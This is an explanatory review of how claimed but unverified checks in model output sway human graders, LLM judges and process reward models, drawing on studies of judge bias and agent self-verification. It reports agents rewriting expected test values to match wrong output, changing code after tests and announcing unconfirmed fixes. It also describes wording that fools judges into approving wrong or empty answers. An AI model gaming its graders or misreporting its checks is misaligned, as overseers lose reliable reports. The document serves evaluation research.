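# How unverified checks persuade human graders, LLM judges and process reward models

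## What a grader sees, and when trusting a claimed check is a mistake

An unverified check is a passage that presents an answer as checked when the reader has no evidence that an effective check took place. Language models often write such passages. For example, they end a calculation with "let me double-check" or report that the tests pass, sometimes without having checked anything.

A grader usually has to approve an answer. The grader may be a person, a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model, whose score developers use to select answers or to train another model. If claimed checks make a grader more likely to approve wrong answers, developers who rely on its verdicts can end up with wrong answers that look well checked.

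### One wrong sum, written four ways

The sum 47 + 38 + 26 is 111. A model that carries 1 instead of 2 gets 101, and it can present that wrong answer in several ways.

| Version | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | 47 + 38 + 26 = 101. |
| Check-like wording | 47 + 38 + 26 = 101. Wait, let me double-check that. Yes, 101 is right. |
| Fabricated support | 47 + 38 + 26 = 101. Adding in another order, 26 + 38 = 54, and 54 + 47 = 101. |
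| Check that can be rerun | 47 + 38 + 26 = 101. To check, take 26 and then 38 away from 101. That should leave 47. |

The bare answer gives a grader only the claim. Check-like wording consists of phrases that sound like reflection or checking but add no support. Deleting everything after the first "101" leaves the case for 101 just as strong.

Fabricated support adds invented content, which can be a fact, a step or a report of progress. Here 26 + 38 is really 64, and the false 54 is the value needed to make the total 101. Anyone can catch a false sum, but it is much harder to catch a made-up quotation from a long document or a false report that a program passed tests nobody else has run.

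The last version gives a procedure and the result it should produce, so a grader can carry it out. Subtracting 26 from 101 gives 75, and subtracting 38 from that gives 37, not 47, so the answer is wrong. The check is effective because its result depends on whether the answer is right, but it only helps if the grader does the subtraction. A grader who reads "to check" and moves on has one more unverified check, regardless of what the model did before writing it.

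### What each grader receives and returns

People usually grade under time pressure. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes two grading tasks that show how little evidence a person may have. For reading questions, each grader got a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), a question, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. The time limit was three minutes, far less than most people need to read the passage, so the model's argument was bound to influence the grade. For programming, graders got a problem and a program, and had ten minutes in which they could write test cases and run the code. In both tasks they reported their confidence that the output was correct, in steps of 25 points from 0% to 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

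An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether an answer is right, or which of two answers is better. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), the prompt typically contains the user's question, one or more responses, the grading criteria and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a score, a preference or a ranking, with or without a written explanation. One template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge write out its reasoning, then rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Because one score covers all three qualities, a response could gain a point for looking careful without being more accurate.

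If the prompt includes the reference answer, 111, the judge only has to notice that the solution's answer, 101, is different, and the text around the 101 should hardly matter. Without the reference, the judge must either do the sum or go by how the solution reads. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends reference answers for factual tasks in which the judge may lack reliable knowledge, which are also the tasks in which a judge without a reference is least able to check a confident claim.

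A reward model returns a number and usually no explanation. It receives no criteria when it grades because, as *JudgeStealer* notes, its training data has already fixed them. An outcome reward model scores only the final answer, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design, in which the model receives the problem and the solution up to a given step and returns a score between 0 and 1 for that step. For the sum with fabricated support, a PRM would score the line with the first 101, and then the line with the false 54, given everything before it. In the version with check-like wording, "let me double-check that" may itself count as a step and get a score, though it contains no arithmetic to assess.

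All of these graders receive only text. They have no record of whether the model did the work the text describes, and they can learn more only by doing some work themselves, as the programming graders could by running the code.

### How verdicts become training signals

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human ratings of outputs, train a reward model to imitate those ratings, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model. Other kinds of reinforcement learning replace those scores with an LLM judge's verdicts or a PRM's step scores.

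Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards that are easy to confuse. The true reward is, for their tasks, whether the answer is correct. The human reward is the approval of people with limited time. The training reward is a cheap automatic stand-in for human approval, and it is the only one that training optimises. Because developers derive it from human approval, it can have the same weaknesses as human judgment.

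In the rubric-based training described in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge gives a verdict of 0 or 1 on each of several weighted criteria. The reward is the weighted sum of the verdicts, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for a correct final answer and 2 points for checking the work. The bare 101 earns 0. The 101 with "let me double-check that" earns 2/7, or about 0.29, if the judge takes the phrase for a check. The training method scales each reward against the other attempts at the same prompt, so if every attempt at the sum is wrong, training favours the wrong attempts that mention a check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the combined reward as a proxy objective, and in this example the claimed check raises that reward even though the answer is still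 wrong.

### The false positive rate

The number to watch is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts as right:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

Measuring it requires answers that are already known, by other means, to be right or wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) runs the judge on a small labelled set and compares its verdicts with the labels. To compare a model before and after training, Wen and colleagues counted only the questions it got wrong both times, so that a change in which questions it missed could not distort the comparison.

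Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, can be high even when the false positive rate is terrible. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts everything. On a set in which 80% of the answers are right, such a judge has 80% accuracy and a false positive rate of 100%. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) notes that raw accuracy rewards leniency "almost by construction" on a set with a base rate of 80.4%.

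A judge's accuracy can even improve while it becomes easier to persuade. In an invented example, a judge grades 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong, and accepts 680 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. That makes 860 correct verdicts and a false positive rate of 10%. When check-like wording is added to every answer, the judge accepts ten percentage points more of each kind, or 760 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 86% to 92%, but the false positive rate doubles to 20%.

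*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, because that average doesn't depend on how many right answers the test set contains. A judge that accepts everything scores 50% on this measure. But the measure misses the change in the invented case, where balanced accuracy is 87.5% both with and without the added wording. The wording mainly changed the judge's decision criterion (how much apparent support it needs before accepting) and hardly changed its discriminability (how well it tells right from wrong). Detecting the wording's effect on wrong answers requires comparing the false positive rate with and without it.

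False positives also inflate the scores that people report for models, and they do so most where a model is weak. Lee and colleagues work through a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones. For a model that is right a fraction θ of the time, the expected approval rate is

$$0.9\,\theta + 0.3\,(1-\theta).$$

A model that is right on 20% of questions would therefore appear to be right on 42%. The judge overestimates accuracy until the true figure reaches 75%, and underestimates it above that.

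### When persuasion is an error

A grader who accepts a wrong answer because of a claimed check may still have reasoned well. If models that have checked their work are more often right, and more often say that they checked, then the claim is evidence that the answer is right, and it is reasonable for a grader to use it. The mistake is giving the claim more weight than Bayes' rule justifies.

In the odds form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), the odds of a hypothesis after some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by a likelihood ratio. For a claimed check this becomes

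$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

The claim affects the result only through the last fraction, which compares how often the claim appears in right answers with how often it appears in wrong ones. How sincere the claim sounds matters only to the extent that sincere-sounding claims are more common in right answers.

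In a made-up example, a grader sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. A claimed check appears in 80 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. Of the 140 answers with a claim, 80 are right, so the claim should raise the grader's confidence that an answer is right from 50% to about 57%. That is a small increase for a phrase as reassuring as "I have verified this". A missing claim is stronger evidence here, because only 20 of the 60 answers without one are right, which should lower the grader's confidence to about 33%.

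If training makes the claim equally common in right and wrong answers, the ratio is 1 and the grader's belief should not change, whether the claim appears in 95% of both or 5% of both. If the claim becomes more common in wrong answers than in right ones, for example because a model writes "let me double-check" mostly when it is struggling, the ratio falls below 1 and a claimed check should make the grader more suspicious.

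The starting odds matter too. On hard questions where only one answer in five is right, the same 4-to-3 ratio raises the probability that an answer is right from 20% to 25%. A grader who approves such an answer because of the claimed check is approving one that still has a 75% chance of being wrong.

The ratio can change without the text looking any different, and graders may be slow to notice. In *Persuasion*, a survey of the economic evidence, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) give the example of a university that starts giving A's to more of its students. An A should then change an employer's belief less than it used to. They also describe a rival theory in which people discount too little for the credibility of the source. The stock market data they review suggest that this varies between investors. Large investors did not respond to "buy" recommendations from analysts whose own firms had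 banking business with the company, while small investors appeared to take them at face value. A grader who learned how much to trust "I checked this" before a model went through training, and still trusts it as much afterwards, is in the same position as the small investors.

The false positive rate alone doesn't show whether a grader is making a mistake by trusting claimed checks. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* shows that a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to present can make even a fully rational judge convict more often. Something similar can happen with claimed checks. Suppose a grader knows that 45% of answers are right and accepts any answer that is more likely right than wrong. With no other information, the grader rejects everything, so the false positive rate is zero. If answers then include claimed checks in the proportions of the example above, an answer with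 a claim is about 52% likely to be right. The grader accepts every answer with a claim, including 60% of all the wrong answers. Yet the grader has followed Bayes' rule exactly and makes slightly more correct decisions than before (58% against 55%).

The same caution applies to experiments that add claims to answers artificially. Adding the same sentence about checking to right and wrong answers alike sets the ratio to 1. A grader that doesn't know this may still be applying, perhaps correctly, the ratio that holds in ordinary model output. If it approves more of the wrong answers, the experiment has shown that the sentence influences the grader. Whether the grader made a mistake depends on how often claimed checks accompany right answers, and how often wrong ones, in the output it normally grades.

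## How often a claimed check is a real one

The studies in this section record whether models ran a check before reporting success and what that check could have caught. Two of them also record how often the check passed right work and wrong work. None counts claimed checks separately for right and wrong answers, so we can't calculate the likelihood ratio that Bayes' rule requires from their data.

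### Unperformed, inadequate and good checks

A model may write the same sentence, "I checked this and it is right," whether it ran no check, a check too weak to catch an error, or a good one.

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, offer a way to tell these cases apart. They divide every verification into the claim an author states, the artefact a computer runs (such as a test script or a formal version of a theorem) and the verdict the tool outputs (such as "proof accepted"). A sound tool guarantees that the verdict is true of the artefact, but not that the artefact matches the claim. In one case they list, a translation into Lean (a program that checks formal proofs) changed "odd" to "prime". The formal statement still compiled, but any proof of it would prove a different theorem.

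The wrong sum from the previous section, 47 + 38 + 26 = 101, illustrates all three possibilities. If the model writes "double-checked" and does nothing else, the check is unperformed, because there is no artefact and no verdict. If the model tests whether the total is odd, as the sum of one odd and two even numbers must be, the total passes. That check ran and its result was true, but it is inadequate because 101 and the right answer, 111, are both odd, so it could not have exposed the mistake. The subtraction from the previous section does expose the mistake, so it is a good check.

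A grader who asks for a log of the work can catch a check that was never performed, but an inadequate check is harder to catch this way because it was run and its log shows a pass.

### Agents with tools nearly always run something

Terminal agents are language models that work by typing commands into a computer. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran ten of them on 89 tasks, three times each, and located the first point in each run at which the agent had a complete solution. The agents ran a check after that point in 99.53% of runs, although their basic instructions did not tell them to. A check counted only if the agent obtained outside evidence, for instance by running the program, compiling it or printing a file it had made. A statement that the work looked correct did not count.

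However, even looking to see whether a file exists counted as a check, so an agent that reports "I verified the output" may have verified very little.

When a model reasons in plain text without tools, any check has to take place in that text. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) split the reasoning of four models on four mathematics benchmarks into steps and had GPT-5 label them. Steps in which the model reflected on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the total. For Qwen3-8B, about 40–58% of these reflective steps rechecked an earlier result. Roughly 85–95% of the rechecks only reaffirmed that result, and few found and corrected an error.

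The percentages don't show that most of these rechecks were empty, because a good check should reaffirm a right result. Suppose 90 of 100 rechecks reaffirm the earlier result. If 90 of the results were right, the model may have caught every error. If only 80 were right, it missed at least half of them. The percentages are consistent with both cases because they don't separate rechecks of right results from rechecks of wrong ones. Long and colleagues also built a method that cuts off rechecks when similar ones have rarely found errors. It reduced the text the models generated by up to 20.3% with no loss of accuracy, so the rechecks it removed were contributing little, whatever the reason.

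In their data, reflective steps were most common on MATH500, which is easier than the competition problems in the same study. This may count against the guess that models write "let me check" mostly when they are struggling. But the comparison is between benchmarks, and among equally hard questions, models could still write more reflective steps when they get the answer wrong.

The case report *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models claim work they never did. It covers ten announcements in which an agent on a live platform said it had fixed a particular piece of code. Four of the ten (40%) failed a check for the fix in the named file. The relevant code was in a different file in two of those cases and in a directory outside the search in a third. Lei and Lei could not reproduce the negative result in the fourth. None of the four clearly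 shows the agent claiming a fix that nobody made. Lei and Lei also operate the agent and checked its claims themselves, so the 40% should not be used as a rate for anything else.

### Checks that run and still miss the error

For agents that can run code, inadequate checks seem to be a much bigger problem than checks that were never run. The most detailed evidence comes from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026). It tested six models on 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, which computes how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces. The models worked in two agent set-ups that let them run and revise their code before submitting it.

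Independent tests rejected 249 of the completed submissions. Three language models then labelled what was wrong with the agents' own checks of those submissions, and a fourth settled the 145 cases where the labels differed. A submission could receive several labels.

| Problem with the agent's check | Failed submissions, of 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It left out relevant cases | 182 (73.1%) | The agent tested only a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
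| It relied on general properties | 175 (70.3%) | The agent took the symmetry of a matrix as support for the whole calculation |
| It shared an error or untested assumption with the program | 71 (28.5%) | The agent misread a material parameter in the same way in both |
| The agent adjusted the test, or its reading of the result, to fit | 30 (12.0%) | The agent replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
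| The agent changed the code after testing it | 15 (6.0%) | The untested change produced a negative value for accumulated strain |
| The pass mark was too loose | 11 (4.4%) | The permitted error was larger than the expected result, so an output of zero would pass |

Omitted cases and reliance on general properties occurred together in 137 submissions, so 220 of the 249 (88%) had at least one of these two problems. The labelling rules did not allow "no verification" to appear alongside any problem in the table, so the agent had run checks in all 220, and at most 29 of the failures involved no check. In the 15 cases of late changes, the agent could truthfully say that its tests had passed, but they had passed on a different version of the code.

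These labels cover only failed submissions, including ones where the agent's own tests may not have passed. Correct submissions might have had equally patchy tests. So the table shows how wrong code can get past an agent's checks, but it doesn't show that patchy tests are a sign of wrong code.

Being good at a task doesn't guarantee being good at testing it. When Hamdi and colleagues had 15 models write programs and tests separately, Claude Fable 5.1 was the best programmer, with 87.1% of its programs correct. Yet only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best tests, 82.6% of which did both.

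Tests that share a mistake with the work they check are especially hard to spot from the outside, because they all pass. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, asked agents to write programs that accept every valid solution to a task and reject the rest, then examined 16 faulty programs by hand. In eight, the agent had tried its program only on solutions that the faulty rule already allowed. One program wrongly rejected software repairs that touched certain files. The agent's trial repairs never touched those files, so all its tests came out as intended, and more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the error.

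For the remaining eight programs, the agent never saw a complete correct solution pass and said so in its final message, so a grader who read those messages would have known. Yin and colleagues picked the 16 cases to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each kind is. The mistakes were also rejections of valid solutions, while the more important error here is accepting wrong ones. But a test that relies on the same mistaken assumption as a wrong answer can also accept that answer.

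A model that simply looks at its answer again runs the same risk. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small models answer questions about medical images. Each model then received the image, the question and its own answer in a new conversation, and had to say whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

Some of that is general leniency, so the researchers also had every model judge wrong answers from the other five without knowing which model wrote them. After they adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the judge had produced it. A judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would then accept roughly 78% to 93% of its own.

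Solving the question again from scratch was also a weak check. When the models did this without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same error or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. The claim "I solved it again and got the same result" can therefore be true but provide little evidence that the result is right. Medical images are a hard case, however. In a comparison of five models, wrong answers got through 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general image questions than on medical ones.

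### What a passed check is worth

Luo et al. and Jin et al. provide enough data to calculate how often a check passes correct work and how often it passes incorrect work. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio for a passed check. For the medical questions, the table shows the benchmarks with the lowest and highest ratios, averaged over the six models.

| Check | Right work passed | Wrong work passed | Likelihood ratio | A 50% chance of being right becomes |
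|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal agent's first check of its first complete solution | 90% | at most 39% | about 2.3 | 70% |
| Model's verdict on its own answer, MedXpert-QA | 80% | 76% | about 1.05 | 51% |
| Model's verdict on its own answer, SLAKE | 88% | 68% | about 1.3 | 56% |

Running code in a real environment is clearly a useful check. Having the same model look at a medical image again helps almost not at all on MedXpert-QA and only a little on SLAKE.

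Terminal tasks are hard, and only 32% of the agents' first complete solutions were right. Even among those that passed the better check, the agent's own, only 52% were right, so a grader who accepted every pass would have been wrong nearly half the time.

The stronger agents' checks were no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the ten agents, detected 70% of its wrong solutions, while Claude Opus 4.8 detected 58% and GPT-5.5 only 50%. A likely reason is that strong agents make subtler mistakes. Solutions that passed Opus 4.8's checks were right 67% of the time, against 30% for Qwen3.5-9B, but only because Opus 4.8 was right much more often to begin with. A grader who trusts a strong model's "tests pass" is relying more on the model's general record than on the test.

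These ratios apply to checks that models performed and may not carry over to the claims a grader reads. Luo and colleagues measured the first round of checking, before the agents made repairs. The agents later fixed about half of the errors they had detected, and 57% of their final solutions were right. The labelling also counted an error as detected whenever a check's output revealed it, even if the agent didn't notice at first, so an agent that overlooked the warning could still have announced that everything passed.

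Claims in final answers may well be weaker evidence than the first checks behind them. An agent that keeps revising until its own checks pass will have a passed check for nearly every answer it submits, right or wrong. One of the two set-ups used by Hamdi and colleagues required a very basic check before submission. The agent's latest run of code had to finish without signalling an error. Under that rule, the six models made 501 submissions, of which 355 were right and 146 were wrong. Every submission could truthfully have included the sentence "my last run finished without errors". The likelihood ratio for that fact is exactly 1, so learning it should not change a grader's belief that the submission has a 71% chance of being right.

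## How check-like wording moves LLM judges

Four studies from 2025 tested whether LLM judges can ignore wording that gives no specific reason to accept an answer. Each compared the judges' verdicts with and without such wording.

Check-like wording often affected the judges' decisions. The effects range from a slightly higher score to the approval of most empty responses, and some of the published evidence is weak. None of the four studies tests an author's plain claim to have checked an answer. The closest wording they test is a sentence claiming that an expert verified it.

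### "Let me think" between two answers

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, introduced THEATER, a benchmark in which a judge chooses between a right answer and a wrong one. They tested 17 judges, from small open models to GPT-5. In the simplest tests, they separated the two answers with a short phrase that was part of neither, such as "wait wait", "let me think" or an announcement of second thoughts. For example, a judge comparing "2+2=4" with "2+2=5" would see "Let me think" between the two sums.

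The judge must pick one of the two answers, so for each percentage point of accuracy it loses, it picks the wrong answer one point more often. Wang, Tang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 10 to 15 points in the worst cases on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with one labelled as better. On factual questions, it typically fell by 2 to 9 points.

The average effects look smaller. Averaging the published accuracies for the three phrases gives losses of about 2 to 10 points on the preference datasets and 1 to 7 on the factual ones. These averages don't always match the paper's summary. For standard models on Truthy-DPO, a set of response pairs that differ in factual accuracy, the summary gives an average loss of 14 points, but accuracy fell from 65% without a phrase to 57%, 56% and 54% with the three phrases, an average loss of 9 points.

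A second mismatch is more worrying. Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, averaged 63% accuracy on Truthy-DPO without a phrase. With "wait" inserted, they averaged 57% in one table, a drop of 6 points, and 67% in another, a gain of 4. In the first table, accuracy was lower with a phrase in 47 of 48 comparisons, so the phrases probably do reduce accuracy, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

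Another design problem is that the wrong answer always came second in these tests, right after the phrase. A judge might treat whatever follows "let me think" as the conclusion, and the phrase would then help the second answer whether it was right or wrong.

Suppose a judge picks the right answer 80% of the time, whether it comes first or second, and a phrase makes the judge choose the second answer ten percentage points more often. Accuracy falls to 70% when the wrong answer is second, but rises to 90% when the right answer is second. If the order is random, accuracy stays at 80% on average. THEATER measured only the case where the wrong answer is second, so its results suggest that the phrases change verdicts, but they don't show that the phrases help wrong answers more than right ones.

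An earlier study, *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), makes the second-position explanation more plausible. It tested the better response in both positions, and DeepSeek's models favoured the later response even without an added phrase. On one preference dataset, DeepSeek-R1 picked the better response 85% of the time when it came second and 60% when it came first. For DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, the figures were 93% and 39%.

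The researchers guessed that the DeepSeek judges treat earlier text as reasoning and later text as the conclusion. When they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the responses, the judges favoured the later one even more. The researchers named this "superficial reflection bias". They reported the phrase's effect only for DeepSeek-family judges and only on preference data, and other judges may well behave differently. On the same dataset, without the phrase, Llama 3.3 favoured the first response, with 90% accuracy when the better response came first and 65% when it came second.

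Five of THEATER's six authors also worked on the earlier study, and both studies used the same four preference datasets. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than a replication by another group would be.

Wang, Tang and colleagues also looked at the judges' reasoning, and argue that the phrases make it sound more certain. Their three printed examples give little support for this. In two, the judge reaches the right answer with and without the phrase. In the third, the verdict changes to the answer before the phrase, which is the opposite of what the second-position explanation predicts.

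### Fake reflection and bare assertion

THEATER's other tests put the two answers in random order instead of fixed positions, and added a passage after both that always backed the wrong one. Some passages were bare assertions that experts or most people favour the wrong answer. Others gave a few sentences of false argument. A third kind imitated reflection, starting from the right answer, reconsidering it and settling on the wrong one.

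Overall, the bare assertion did more harm than the fake reflection. On preference data, reasoning models kept their original verdict in 40% of cases after the assertion and 60% after the fake reflection. Some verdicts may have changed because the researchers ran the judges with some randomness, rather than because of the added text.

The accuracies on two of the datasets are less tidy:

| Passage backing the wrong answer | Truthy-DPO, standard models | Truthy-DPO, reasoning models | Chemistry, standard models | Chemistry, reasoning models |
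|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 63% | 78% | 76% |
| Bare assertion | 49% | 44% | 42% | 55% |
| False argument | 60% | 60% | 43% | 59% |
| Fake reflection | 56% | 53% | 39% | 58% |

The first row comes from the tests with phrases between the answers, so it is only a rough baseline for the other rows. Fake reflection did less harm than the assertion in three of the four columns. For standard models on chemistry, it did the most harm, and they chose the wrong answer more often than the right one.

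Wang, Tang and colleagues suggest that the self-checks in reflective text weaken its message. This seems reasonable, because a passage that begins by favouring the right answer reminds the judge that this answer is a serious candidate. Any reasons the passage then gives may also contain mistakes that the judge can spot, whereas "most experts agree" offers no argument to find fault with.

The chemistry results are probably not due to tone alone. One printed example of fake reflection contains no reflective phrases, only a false calculation that gives −42 kJ/mol, when the two answer choices are −152.3 and −168.7. A judge that errs after reading it may have relied on the bad arithmetic, which would make the error a case of fabricated support.

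Text that supports the wrong answer seems to sway judges much more than text that only sounds thoughtful. On chemistry, standard models lost between 2 and 11 points to the neutral phrases and 35 to 39 points to the passages written to support the wrong answer.

### Sentences that vouch for a wrong solution

THEATER puts the added words outside the answers, while *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts them inside the solution, where a model would normally write that it had checked its work. The researchers had GPT-4o put deliberate errors in its solutions to questions from six mathematics benchmarks. Fourteen judges then scored each solution from 0 to 5 without a reference answer.

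The researchers tried seven rhetorical techniques, usually by adding a single sentence. In five of them, they flattered the judge, asked for sympathy, mentioned the author's effort, claimed majority support, or told the judge that approval suited its role as a logical model. The other two are closer to unverified checks. In the appeal to consistency, they claimed that the judge had given high marks to similar solutions in the past. In the appeal to authority, they claimed that a mathematics expert had verified the solution.

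The paper's main figure, that scores for wrong solutions rose "by up to 8% on average", comes from one combination of judge, benchmark and technique. GPT-3.5-turbo's average score on a set of 40 competition questions rose from 3.88 to 4.19 when the solutions appealed to consistency. Across the four main judges and all six benchmarks, this technique raised scores by about 3.2% on average, more than any other. The paper's own average of 3.55% leaves out the cases in which scores fell.

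The effect of an added sentence on scores depended on its content, even though that content had nothing to do with the mathematics. Appeals to consistency raised scores in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, but requests for sympathy raised them in only 7.

The effect of claiming expert verification is the best available clue to how judges treat a claimed check, and it varied widely between judges. The table shows six of the 14 judges, with the change in score averaged over the six benchmarks.

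| Judge | "An expert verified this" | "You have approved similar work" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1B | +8.6% | +3.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +4.6% | +4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.9% | +4.0% |
| GPT-4o | −1.0% | +1.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | −2.7% | +0.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | −4.5% | −1.2% |

Ten of the 14 judges, including all six Qwen models, gave higher scores on average when a solution claimed expert verification. The other four gave lower scores. GPT-4o mini marked such solutions down on all six benchmarks, and GPT-4o did so on five.

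A lower score for a wrong solution is welcome, but it doesn't mean the judge assessed the mathematics better. The mathematics was the same, so the sentence influenced these judges too. If they also mark down right solutions that claim verification, they have only become stricter. Hwang and colleagues tested only wrong solutions, so their results can't separate a change in how strict a judge is from a change in how well it tells right solutions from wrong ones.

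The study reports average scores rather than verdicts, so it is hard to say how many more wrong answers would pass. The four main judges were already generous, giving the wrong solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 before the researchers added anything. If the pass mark were 4, GPT-3.5-turbo's average would go from failing to passing, because it rose from 3.88 to 4.19, but GPT-4o's average on the same questions rose only from 3.06 to 3.16 and would still be well below the mark.

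Combining techniques had a larger effect. For Qwen2.5 14B, an appeal to consistency alone raised scores by 1.6% to 3.4%, depending on the benchmark. Adding a sentence about the judge's role brought the increase to between 5.8% and 10.6%. This matters because a model that has learned to get high scores from a judge could use several reassuring sentences together.

The researchers also had this judge compare pairs of solutions to 100 questions. When one solution included an appeal to consistency, its share of wins rose from 36% to 42%. The other solution's share fell only from 41% to 40.5%, so nearly all the gain came from comparisons that had been ties. This suggests the appeal mostly helped when the judge saw little difference between the two solutions. With only 100 questions, though, a six-point change could easily be partly due to chance.

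### Approving responses that contain no answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many LLM judges approve responses that contain no answer, even when the judge has a reference answer to compare them with.

The researchers found the problem when a training run went wrong. The model being trained had begun to produce very short outputs that introduced a solution and then stopped, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them. The researchers then gave a range of judges ten near-empty responses to questions from five datasets. Some were reasoning openers, phrases that introduce a solution without giving any of it. Others were blank or contained a single punctuation mark.

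All of these responses are wrong, so the share a judge accepts is its false positive rate. The table gives averages of the published rates for the three English openers and the four blank or punctuation-only responses.

| Judge | Blank or punctuation, all datasets | Openers, all datasets | Openers, school arithmetic | Openers, olympiad-level problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% | 80% | 91% | 83% |
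| LLaMA3-70B | 86% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 28% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16% | 17% | 5% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 17% | 18% | 7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 4% | 12% | 34% | 1% |

The rates for openers are alarming, but comparing them with the second column shows how much the wording contributed. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B accepted openers 17 to 18 percentage points more often than blanks and punctuation. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted both at almost the same rate, and LLaMA3-70B accepted openers slightly less often. Some judges seem to reward text that sounds like reasoning, while others seem to approve almost anything that doesn't contain a visibly wrong answer.

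Ordinary tests would not have revealed this weakness. On normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect agreement). A developer could reasonably have chosen it as a judge on that basis, even though it approves four out of five responses that merely announce a solution.

Zhao and colleagues did not set out to determine why a judge would accept a response with no answer in it. One possible cause is that the judge solves the problem itself instead of assessing the response, then accepts the response because its own solution matches the reference.

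Some of their results fit this idea well. When they showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference, so that it had no question to solve, its average false positive rate over all ten responses fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic. They also had the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B reason at length before judging, and took a majority vote over five attempts. Its false positive rate rose from 13% to 88% on school arithmetic, which it can mostly solve, but barely changed on the olympiad-level problems, which are mostly too hard for it.

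The judge's own problem-solving is probably part of the cause for some judges, but it doesn't explain every result. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted far more openers on the olympiad-level problems than on school arithmetic, and LLaMA3-70B accepted 81% on olympiad-level problems that it is unlikely to have solved. On a set of general reasoning questions, hiding the question only reduced Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 62% to 50%.

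These rates can't be assumed to hold for complete wrong answers, because a near-empty response contains no number that could disagree with the reference. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether adding "let me double-check" to the wrong sum, 101, would make it more likely to be accepted by a judge that has been given the correct total, 111.

### Why the effects differ so much

The 8% is a relative increase in an average score, the 10 to 15 points are a loss of accuracy in a forced choice, and the 80% is the share of empty responses that a judge approved, so the three figures shouldn't be compared directly. A small influence on the judge may also change nothing when an answer is clearly bad, but decide the verdict when the judge is already close to accepting.

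The effect of the wording also depends on how much the judge can work out for itself. In THEATER, the neutral phrases generally reduced accuracy more on preference data than on factual questions. This makes sense, because a judge that can work out the answer to a factual question can check the response against it, but it has less to go on when deciding which of two decent responses is better.

The set-ups also differ in who appears to be speaking. When "let me think" appears between two answers, a judge could read it as part of its own instructions or reasoning. When "most experts agree" follows both answers, the judge could read it as a comment from whoever wrote the prompt. An expert's endorsement inside a solution comes from the solution's author, who would benefit from a good mark, so the judge has a reason to discount it. The apparent speaker may matter as much as the wording, but none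 of the studies varies the speaker while keeping the words the same.

Finally, judges differ in ways that size and age don't fully explain. The claim of expert verification moved GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o in opposite directions. None of the four studies tested a judge newer than GPT-5, so we can't infer from them how the models of 2026 respond.

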